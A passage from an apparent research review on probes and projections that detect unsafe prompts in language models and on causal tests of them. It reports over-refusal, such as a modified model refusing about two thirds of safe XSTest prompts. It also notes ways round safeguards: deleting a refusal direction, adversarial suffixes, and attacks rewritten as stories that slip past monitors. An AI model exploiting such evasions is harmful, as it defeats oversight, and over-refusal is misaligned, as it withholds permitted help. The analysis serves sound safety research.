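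The advantage was smaller on prompts from other authors. Tsatsos tested the same kinds of classifier on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The text classifier's AUC was 0.640, and the probes' AUCs ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts, 29 to 42 percent of the harmless ones that sound dangerous, and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. A test whose only harmless prompts were ordinary instructions would have missed the higher false-alarm rate.

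Tsatsos also set a threshold to catch 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and it caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The drop again suggests that thresholds don't transfer between datasets, though overfitting may explain part of it. The probes had trained on all of XSTest before this test, and training prompts tend to get more extreme scores than new ones. A threshold set on held-out XSTest prompts would give a fairer comparison.

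### Could hedged wording explain RepV?

RepV's projection may work by recognizing the kind of rationale, perhaps a hedged one, that its interpreter, o1-mini, writes when it reaches a wrong verdict. Yang and colleagues hold a similar view, that the space mainly captures the interpreter's reasoning. As evidence, they point out that plans for the indoor robot and the drone occupy nearly the same regions of the space as the driving plans. This is weak evidence, because a partly collapsed projection would put almost any plan in those regions.

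They did not test whether hedging signals o1-mini's mistakes, and the one hedged rationale they quote is weak evidence. There is some evidence from other models.

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted hedges such as "maybe" and checks such as "let me verify" in the written reasoning of seven models. They divided the number of hedges by one more than the number of checks. This ratio distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.75. Reasoning without hedges led to the right answer 96 percent of the time.

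*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker connection between hedging and error in short answers to factual questions. Five models hedged in 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, and the AUC was only 0.56. RepV's rationales are short explanations, so they may be closer to this case. If o1-mini hedged at these rates, only about a quarter of its wrong verdicts would contain hedging. The projection would need other clues to do well, unless o1-mini was rarely wrong.

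Researchers could test the idea in several steps:

1. **Separate the inputs.** Train one projection on the rationales alone, one on the plans alone and one on both. If the rationales alone do as well as both together, the projection gains nothing from seeing the plan.
2. **Count hedges.** Measure how well the number of hedges predicts o1-mini's mistakes on held-out plans. Pandey and colleagues found that models hedge in different ways, so the word list should come from o1-mini's own rationales.
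3. **Check the verdict as a shortcut.** Suppose o1-mini is right in 95 of 100 cases when it accepts a plan, but wrong in 60 of 100 when it rejects one. Trusting every acceptance and reversing every rejection would be 77.5 percent accurate. A projection could learn this rule if the rationale reveals the verdict.
4. **Change only the hedging.** Rewrite each rationale in a hedged and a confident version with the same content, and see whether the plan changes sides in the projected space. Rewriting can itself change the style, so a third version should change the wording but keep the original amount of hedging.
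5. **Change only the plan.** Take a plan that obeys a rule and delete the line that stops the robot for pedestrians, leaving the verdict and the rationale as they were. If the model checker confirms that the edited plan breaks the rule, the correct label has flipped. A projection that relies only on the rationale's wording will leave the plan on the same side.

The fifth step is slightly artificial, because the old rationale may no longer describe the edited plan. But it needs no human labels, since the model checker provides the right answer.

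Hedging would be a legitimate but fragile clue for detecting o1-mini's mistakes, because an instruction to write confidently could remove it and another interpreter might hedge differently. RepV's tests on new robots all used o1-mini. A good leave-one-source-out test would instead train on o1-mini's rationales and test on another language model's.

### A procedure for testing a projection

Developers can combine these tests as follows:

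1. Collect safe and unsafe prompts from several sources. For as many unsafe prompts as possible, write a safe counterpart with the same structure and similar vocabulary, then paraphrase both in the same way.
2. Keep each pair and its paraphrases together, either in the training data or in the test data. Hold out whole groups of pairs that use the same words or templates.
3. Train text-only classifiers on the same splits, using word counts, short strings of characters and prompt length. Include a linear probe on the unprojected vectors.
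4. Report how often the unsafe prompt in a held-out pair scores higher than the safe one. Chance is 50 percent, and no threshold is involved.
5. Leave out each source in turn, along with any closely related ones. Report the AUC for its unsafe prompts against a common pool of harmless prompts that also come from unseen sources. The pool should include harmless prompts that sound dangerous.
6. Choose a threshold before looking at the left-out source, and report separately how many unsafe prompts it catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

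Writing pairs takes a lot of work. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) makes vocabulary less informative with less work, by starting with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly keeping the half that a word-count classifier separates least well from harmless ones. The remaining prompts may be mislabeled more often than the rest, so someone should check a sample. The filter also targets only one kind of text classifier, and the remaining prompts could still differ from harmless ones in format or tone.

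A projection that does well on left-out sources but gets only about half of the pairs right has probably learned a style or vocabulary common to unsafe collections. One that does well on pairs but poorly on left-out sources may have learned how one team writes its pairs, or a kind of harm that the left-out sources don't contain. Text-only classifiers help distinguish these cases. If they do as well as the projection on a test, the projection's success on that test is no evidence that it has found anything beyond the wording.

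## Whether the model uses what the projection finds

A projection can accurately detect harm from more than the wording alone, even if the model never uses that information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the model's internal vectors and see how its behavior changes. This test requires a projection that works on vectors from the model whose behavior they want to explain.

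### Whose vectors the projection uses

RepV does not meet this condition. Yang and colleagues say they are looking for safety signals in "the model's encoded activations", but the 1,536 numbers that RepV projects come from a separate text encoder, which receives only finished text. RepV has no access to the internal vectors of the models that write the plan and the rationale, so its projection can't show anything about how the planner represents safety. Editing an embedding could change RepV's verdict but not the plan, which the planner has already written.

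Yang and colleagues used RepV to change the planner by fine-tuning it on 150 plans that RepV rated at least 80 percent likely to obey the rule. They report 10 to 20 percent better compliance than with their baselines. But the planner learned from the text of the selected plans. A human inspector who picked out good plans could have had the same effect, so the improvement doesn't show that the distinction RepV draws was already in the planner.

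Projections such as SaP's, which work on a language model's own vectors, do allow causal tests.

### Information that a model does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network's vectors can contain information that is useless for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One network saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help it choose the answer. A second network learned from the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They trained a probe to predict the tense of sentences from each network's vectors. They did the same for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

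The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent for one type of network. Guessing would give 50.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes did almost as well when the property could not have helped with the task. The control was imperfect, because the automatic rule for sorting sentences by tense matched the standard labels only 89 percent of the time. But an artificial task without this problem gave a similar result. Networks had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, although the "c" had nothing to do with the answer. Smaller networks did the task equally well but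 kept less of this irrelevant information.

Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. With random starting vectors, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Language models also learn a lot from general text before any safety training. A projection can combine whatever predicts the safety labels, including features that don't affect whether the model helps with a request.

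### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use directly, by removing a property from a model's vectors and measuring the damage. They trained a linear probe to predict the property and then deleted the direction that the probe relied on. If w is that direction, scaled to length one, the edited vector is

h − (w·h)w.

With w = (1, 0), for example, the earlier explosives prompt moves from (4, 1) to (0, 1), and the birdhouse prompt moves from (1, 2) to (0, 2). The first coordinate no longer distinguishes them. Other directions may still predict the property, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the edited vectors, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until a probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

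They applied this to the final layer of BERT and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word from the edited vectors. In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its normal accuracy was about 94 percent. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (guessing) | BERT's accuracy after deletion | After deleting random directions |
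|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The contrast between the two part-of-speech rows and the last row is the main result. A probe could easily tell which words start a phrase, yet BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Deleting parts of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage, although six are too few to measure a correlation well.

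The random control also weakens Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical relations are important for predicting words. Deleting these relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and deleting any 738 ruins its predictions. BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words was 4.7 percent whether grammatical relations or random directions were deleted, so this test gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

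The method also tests only whether the layers after the edit use the information, so it can miss earlier use. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the information about them in the final vectors would be left over from that processing.

### How to test a safety direction

The same approach works for a direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts:

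1. Fit the direction on one set of prompts and run the causal test on others. Fix the layer and the position in the text in advance, or choose them on a third set.
2. Delete the direction and let the model continue from the edited vectors. Train a new probe to check that the label is really gone.
3. Shift other prompts along the direction, replacing h with h + αw. Keep α within the normal distance between safe and unsafe prompts, because a large enough push in many directions will disrupt a model.
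4. Repeat both edits with random directions, using the same number of directions and shifts of the same length. Vectors often vary little along a random direction, so it also helps to delete a direction for something irrelevant, such as prompt length, along which they vary about as much.
5. Check several kinds of behavior. If the direction represents harm, a harmless request shifted toward "unsafe" should lead the model to refuse it, to describe it as dangerous when asked, and perhaps to add warnings. Its answers to arithmetic questions should stay the same.

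The last step distinguishes a direction that represents a safety concept from one that only makes the model refuse or stops it from working properly. If deleting the direction has no effect, the model may not use it, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the model.

A nonlinear projection is harder to test because it has no single direction to delete. A projection like RepV's maps many different input vectors to the same 10 numbers, so moving a point in the projected space doesn't determine how to edit the original vector. Researchers could follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the vector changes the projection's score the most. But the gradient differs from prompt to prompt, and following it may exploit quirks of the projection that don't affect the model's behavior. A linear direction is therefore better for the causal test, even if a nonlinear projection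 classifies more accurately.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The best-known result of this kind concerns the "refusal direction", which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. As *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) summarizes it, deleting this direction bypasses a chatbot's safety training, and steering toward it makes the chatbot refuse. This is strong evidence that the direction affects behavior, but it does not show what the direction represents.

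The usual method can't show whether the model uses what the projection finds. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies this method to 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, subtracting the average harmless vector from the average harmful one at the last token. A safety-trained chatbot refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect either harm or the coming refusal. It could also reflect the style of the two collections.

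In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by including harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared vectors at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which includes the fixed markers that chat software adds after the user's message. They chose these positions because models refused much less often without these markers.

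Zhao and colleagues found that the prompts formed different groups at the two positions:

| Prompt | At the end of the instruction, closer to | At the end of the whole input, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | refused harmful prompts | answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | answered harmless prompts | refused harmful prompts |

The vectors thus group by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's response at the second. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

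Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their examples illustrate the typical effects:

| Request | Normal reply | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
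|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

This test can distinguish harmfulness from refusal because "No", the usual word of refusal, is here the answer for a harmless request. The harmfulness direction changed the answer as expected if it represents harm. Adding the refusal direction pushed the answer to the bomb request toward "No", whereas a harmfulness direction should push it away from "No".

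Zhao and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that steering along the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. If the direction just makes the word "No" more likely, the model would answer "No" to the cake request whatever its judgment was. They agree, in a discussion of their forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that the direction may work in a "more shallow" way, by producing refusal words. The test also doesn't rule out that the harmfulness direction partly represents something close to harm, such as violent subject matter, and that this could change the answer in the same way.

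Given these results, a projection trained on refused and answered prompts will probably learn to detect whether the model is about to refuse if its vectors come from the end of the input. It would then label a successful jailbreak "safe", because the model is about to comply, and label a harmless question "unsafe" if the model wrongly refuses it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains. Training models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

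If the model refuses exactly the prompts labeled harmful, the labels don't fully settle whether the projection finds harmfulness or refusal. Developers should include harmful prompts the model answers and harmless prompts it refuses in the test data, and report which group the projection puts each in. They should also compare positions in the text, since the same projection method could find harmfulness at one position and refusal a few tokens later.

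Refusal may not have a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found geometrically distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. Steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the models refused, and the main difference was in how they phrased the refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports a similar effect on phrasing in Gemma-2-9B-IT, and random directions produced it in none of 150 steering trials. A successful steering test therefore shows that a direction can influence refusals, but not that it is the only one that can or the one the model normally uses.

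### A safety bit that controls the model

A model's behavior can also be controlled without an accurate judgment of safety. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) inserted a module halfway through the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to act as a switch. The module outputs a "safety bit", which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, along with other bits that carry no safety label.

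Feng and colleagues first trained the module to classify 18,000 ordinary instructions as safe and 18,000 prompts from a safety dataset as unsafe. They then trained the upper half of the model to respond according to the bit. They paired each of 9,000 ordinary instructions with a helpful answer when the bit was 1 and a stock refusal when it was 0. Since the instruction was the same in both cases, the model could determine which response to give only from the bit.

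They tested the result on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts have similar vocabulary.

| Version | Helped with safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set to "unsafe" by hand | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set to "safe" by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set by the model | 32.8% | 99.5% |

Setting the bit to "unsafe" by hand worked every time, so the bit clearly affects the model's behavior. But when the model set the bit itself, it refused about two thirds of the safe prompts, including "How can I kill a Python process?" It responded appropriately to only about 62 percent of all prompts.

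The first-stage classifier had performed very well on held-out prompts from its own sources, with average scores of about 17 for safe prompts and −14 for unsafe ones and a boundary at zero. Feng and colleagues attribute the refusals on XSTest to a cautious classifier facing deliberately ambiguous prompts. Another possible explanation is that the classifier learned differences in vocabulary and style, as the probes of Wang and colleagues did, because its safe and unsafe training prompts came from different collections. Irrelevant text could also mislead it. Adding a suffix to one set of harmful questions raised the attack success rate from 2.8 to 20.4 percent, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to the suffix shifting the safety score.

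The bit's control over refusals came from the second stage, where all the instructions were ordinary and the bit was unrelated to harm. Feng and colleagues point out that the same training could produce a switch between English and Chinese, or between formal and casual writing. A bit tied to an arbitrary label could control refusals just as well.

The bit doesn't fully control refusal either. Feng and colleagues describe it as the only factor that determines whether the model helps or refuses, but with the bit set to "safe", the model still refused 39 percent of unsafe prompts, nearly as many as the original model did. So some of the original model's refusal behavior remains and doesn't depend on the bit. A causal test should try both settings, because a variable that can cause refusals may not be able to prevent them.

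### Interventions that create the effect they measure

The Safe Transformer acquired its switch through training. An intervention on an ordinary model can also change its output by opening a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one input to another.

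Their simplest example is a network that returns the number it receives. It turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the network uses only the third.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in information from a run on 3, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the third number. The internal state for 1 is (1, 0, 1). Patching moves this state along the direction until its projection matches that of (3, 0, 3), which gives (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, just as if we had changed the number that the network uses. The patch picked up the difference between the inputs from the first number but changed the output through the second, which is normally inactive.

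Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that stop just before a name. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The model normally rates "Mary" as a more likely next word than "John". The researchers searched for a direction that carries information about which name came first, and measured the percentage by which patching along it reduced the correct name's advantage. A reduction of 100 percent means the correct name has no advantage on average.

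| What they patched | Direction inside one layer's hidden units | Direction in the main stream of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the vectors at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the first column, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that later calculations ignore. Patching the whole layer should transfer at least as much information, but it slightly strengthened the correct answer. The second column shows a successful case, where the effect hardly depends on such a part and patching the whole vector works about as well. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction in the layer's hidden units after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

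It is debatable whether every such case should be called an illusion. Makelov and colleagues note that in their three-number example, rotating the coordinates swaps which direction looks real and which looks misleading. They argue that this doesn't work in real models, where the rotation would have to mix separate components.

A comparison with random directions would not have exposed the problem, because few random directions would change the model's answer and the misleading one would still stand out. Researchers testing a safety direction should therefore also remove any part of it that later layers can't use and patch the whole component. The risk is greatest if they found the direction by searching for the largest effect on refusals. Taking the difference between group averages involves no such search, but a large shift along that direction can still activate a route the model normally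 doesn't use.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Causal tests can also become meaningless if the projection is too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method for testing whether a network follows a given algorithm. Researchers train an invertible map φ that transforms a vector h so that certain coordinates stand for a step in the algorithm. They compute φ(h), replace those coordinates with the ones from another input, apply φ⁻¹, and let the network continue. If its output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap, the network supposedly implements the algorithm.

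Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible map, it can align any network with any algorithm for the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs have different vectors in every layer.
- Every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
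- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions help explain the result. If every input has its own vector, a flexible enough map can in effect look up the input. If each output has at least one vector that produces it, the map can send the swapped coordinates to one that produces the desired output.

In practice the problem appeared even in networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that picks the right name from the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, language models with random weights matched the algorithm's output in 100 percent of held-out tests. The largest model learned to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. (Nonlinear maps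 did not always succeed. For one algorithm on a simpler task, accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was still too small.)

Moving from probing to causal tests therefore doesn't settle how complex a projection should be allowed to be. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the results of causal tests depend on an assumption about how networks encode information, for example that they encode it linearly. For safety projections, a useful check is to repeat the whole causal test, including training the map, on a copy of the model with random weights. If the map can make that copy "refuse" too, its success on the real model is little evidence that the model uses what the projection finds.

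### What it takes to represent safety

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for a vector in a language model to represent a property: the vector must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the vector must be able to misrepresent the property. A smoke alarm can misrepresent fire because it is meant to signal fires and sometimes goes off without one, whereas smoke only carries information about fire.

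Held-out tests address the first condition, and interventions address the second. The third needs a standard of correctness, because a point's position alone doesn't show whether the vector misrepresents the input. For example, a vector that puts "How can I kill a Python process?" on the unsafe side may misrepresent a harmless question as harmful, or it may correctly represent that the question contains a violent word.

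The model's response can help decide between them. If the model refuses the question and warns that answering could cause harm, it is treating the question as harmful, and the vector is a plausible cause of the mistake. Researchers could then shift the vector to the safe side and check whether the refusal and the warning both change. If the model simply explains how to stop the process, the vector more likely represents the wording, or something the model doesn't use.

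RepV's projection arguably carries information about o1-mini's mistakes, and the model checker provides a standard for when the projection is wrong. But the planner doesn't use the projected vectors, so they are not the planner's representation of safety. The Safe Transformer's bit is a better candidate because it carries some information about harm, the model uses it, and the first stage of training taught it to classify prompts by safety. Given that training, refusing the Python question counts as an error, and the bit can represent safety despite such errors. The harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues is the strongest candidate, because it was present before anyone trained a projection and it changed the models' answers about harm.

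Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set four standards for a related case, representations that resemble beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence would mean, for example, that a model doesn't represent a request as harmful and a paraphrase of it as harmless. Uniformity would mean that it represents harm the same way across subjects. The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can vary between kinds of risk, and David and Fomin found that directions for different attack sources in Gemma nearly lined up with each other only when an instruction was added. A projection trained on all kinds of harm at once could hide such differences. To test for uniformity, researchers can fit a direction on fraud alone and check whether shifting the representations of requests about weapons along it changes the model's answers about them.

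## Using a separating projection as a detector

A projection can be a good detector even if it doesn't correspond to a concept of safety and the model never uses the information it extracts. An email filter that blocks spam by its vocabulary doesn't represent fraud, but it works as long as spammers keep using the same words. A detector only has to be reliable on the inputs it will receive, with few enough false alarms for its operators to handle.

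### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to flag conversations in which a language model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used vectors from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which the model already computes when it answers. The design that performed best on development data gave each token a score and a weight, then took the weighted average of the scores.

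GPT-4o wrote the training examples. To keep the probes from relying on single words, the researchers removed examples that a word-count classifier found too easy. They then tested the probes on six outside collections, including medical transcripts and texts about mental health, where the average AUC was above 0.91.

With a threshold that gave false alarms on 1 percent of the low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones. The best language model used as a monitor caught 55 percent. The probes took about a million times less compute to run than the larger language models. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes miss too much to work alone where false alarms affect users directly, but could be a good first filter.

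Despite the filtering, some of the probe's mistakes depended on a single word. It flagged a question about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

### How many alarms would be correct

Half of the texts in each test collection were high-stakes. On such data, if a detector flags 43 percent of unsafe inputs and 1 percent of safe ones, 98 percent of its alarms are correct (43 out of 44). In practice, unsafe inputs are usually much rarer.

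Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs are unsafe and the detector catches 430 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1 percent of the 999,000 safe inputs, which is 9,990, so only 430 of 10,420 alarms, about 4 percent, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.043 percent without lowering the detection rate.

Whether it is acceptable for only 4 percent of alarms to be correct depends on what happens after an alarm. If a second, more resource-intensive check examines only the flagged inputs, the detector still reduces that check's work by 99 percent. If an alarm blocks the user, the detector blocks about 23 harmless users for every harmful one.

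RepV reverses o1-mini's verdict when the projection flags it, so each false alarm turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. Suppose o1-mini is wrong on 10 of 100 plans, and the projection flags 90 percent of the wrong verdicts and 10 percent of the correct ones. RepV then corrects 9 wrong verdicts and makes 9 correct ones wrong, so its accuracy is the same as o1-mini's.

### Production probes for Gemini

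Google DeepMind has used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the public version of its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on 3,175 prompts, nearly all short, and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data in several ways.

They chose each probe's threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. The table gives some of the error rates in percent. The last row is for a language model prompted to classify the text.

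| Detector | False alarms: ordinary short prompts | False alarms: long harmless prompts | False alarms: harmless security questions | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks | Missed: attacks hidden in a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
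| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |

The first probe missed nearly all attacks in long prompts because it averaged its scores over all the tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is −0.999, practically the same as for a harmless prompt. The second probe used the highest running average. It caught the attacks in long prompts but also raised false alarms, since a long prompt has many more places where the score can be high by chance.

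The selected probe is nonlinear. It passes each token's vector through a small network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It did well on long prompts, although its training data contained none. However, it missed 42.5 percent of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

The probe cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language model. If one prompt in 1,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary short prompts, about 12 percent of the probe's alarms would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a combination in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the roughly 8 percent of prompts where the probe was uncertain. This combination had a lower overall error than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide.

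*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that Anthropic tested on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A linear probe screened every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a fine-tuned language model. Together, the two flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges for refusal. The system needed about 40 times less computation than an earlier one in which a language model checked every exchange.

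Only 0.05 percent of exchanges were flagged, so the false-alarm rate on this traffic can't have been much higher. The rate could be very different for other users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier system based on text classifiers, reports false alarms on 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but on 26 percent of those in GPQA, a harder science test. A chemist might find such a detector unusable even if its average false-alarm rate is very low.

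### A high AUC with no correct alarms

A detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at low false-alarm rates. Suppose 8 of 100 harmless inputs score higher than all 100 harmful ones, and the other 92 score lower than all of them. The AUC is 0.92, but a threshold that allows at most five false alarms is above every harmful input's score, so the detector misses all the harmful inputs.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe on the internal vectors of an AI agent that received tool results containing planted instructions. The probe predicted whether the agent would follow the instructions, with an AUC of 0.92. But at the threshold intended for 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them at least once. For two other detectors, thresholds intended for 10 percent false alarms produced false alarm rates of 18.7 and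 20 percent, because the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether a case is one attempt or one task. Gao let the agent attempt each task ten times. If each harmless attempt has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A developer who reports 5 percent per attempt would then greatly understate how often a task gets interrupted.

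Setting a threshold for rare false alarms also takes many harmless examples. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among n independent harmless cases. The probability that more than 5 percent of new harmless cases will exceed it is at most 0.95ⁿ, so the developer needs 59 cases to keep that probability below 5 percent. The same assurance for a 1 percent false alarm rate takes 299 cases, and for 0.1 percent nearly 3,000. In one experiment, Gao had only 23 harmless cases, so Gao set no threshold.

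*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical methods and finds that calibrating a single threshold is a simple and effective way to get guarantees. But it also warns that the quality of the signal limits how well a monitor can work.

### RepV's probability guarantee

RepV attaches a probability to each verdict. Yang and colleagues call this probability a "probabilistic guarantee". They computed it from the 400 further plans they had set aside for calibration.

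The calculation starts from the average position, or center, of each cluster. Take a new plan whose nearest center is c, at distance d. The guarantee is

1 − (1 − F(d)) × Pr(other label) / Pr(distance ≤ d).

"Other label" means the label that does not belong to c's cluster, so if c is the center of the safe cluster, the other label is "unsafe". F(d) is the share of plans with the other label that are farther than d from c, and 1 − F(d) is therefore the share that are within d. (The paper also describes F as the cumulative distribution of distances for correctly classified plans. That is a different function, which rises with distance for another group of plans, and the proof doesn't work with it.)

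The theorem is Bayes' rule. Suppose 100 of the 400 calibration plans have the other label and 8 of those 100 are within distance d. Then 1 − F(d) is 0.08 and Pr(other label) is 0.25. If 220 of the 400 plans are within d, Pr(distance ≤ d) is 0.55. The guarantee is 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 / 0.55, or 96.4 percent. Counting directly gives the same result, since 212 of the 220 plans within d have the center's label.

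The guarantee is thus an average over the calibration plans no farther from the center than the new plan. But the new plan is at the outer edge of that group, where errors are usually more common. The table divides the same 220 invented plans, with the new plan at a distance of 1.2.

| Distance from the center | Plans | With the other label | With the center's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.0 | 200 | 2 | 99.0% |
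| 1.0 to 1.2 | 20 | 6 | 70.0% |
| All up to 1.2 | 220 | 8 | 96.4% |

The new plan gets a guarantee of 96.4 percent, although only 70 percent of the plans at about its distance have the center's label. Whenever errors become more common with distance, a plan's guarantee is too high. RepV fine-tunes the planner on plans with guarantees of at least 80 percent, so it would include a plan like this one even though the plans at a similar distance suggest a figure of 70 percent.

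The formula also can't detect when a plan is unlike anything in the calibration data. If a plan is farther from the center than all 400 calibration plans, the average includes all of them, so in this example the guarantee would be 75 percent no matter how much farther away the plan is.

Developers could instead estimate the error rate from calibration plans at a similar distance, or fit a smooth curve of error rate against distance. This would take more plans, because small samples give imprecise estimates. If the detector classifies 14 of 20 nearby plans correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 46 to 88 percent.

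### The guarantee of 97.1 percent

The plan for crossing an intersection lay 1.25 from the safe center and 1.10 from the unsafe one, and RepV gave it a guarantee of 0.971. Yang and colleagues conclude that the plan has a 97.1 percent chance of satisfying the rule.

The two distances are fairly similar. If the centers are 2 apart, the plan is only 0.09 from the plane halfway between them. Plans that close to the halfway plane could be misclassified much more often than those near the unsafe center, but the formula averages over both. It uses the distance to the other center only to determine which center is nearer.

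The model checker's confirmation is very weak evidence for the 97.1 percent figure, because a single correct verdict would also be likely if the true probability were 70 percent.

Sampling error also adds uncertainty. A guarantee of 0.971 could mean that 6 of 207 plans had the other label, or 1 of 34. The 95 percent confidence interval would be about 94 to 99 percent in the first case and 85 to nearly 100 percent in the second, so three decimal places suggest more precision than 400 calibration plans can provide. Both intervals describe the average over plans within the distance, not plans at the edge.

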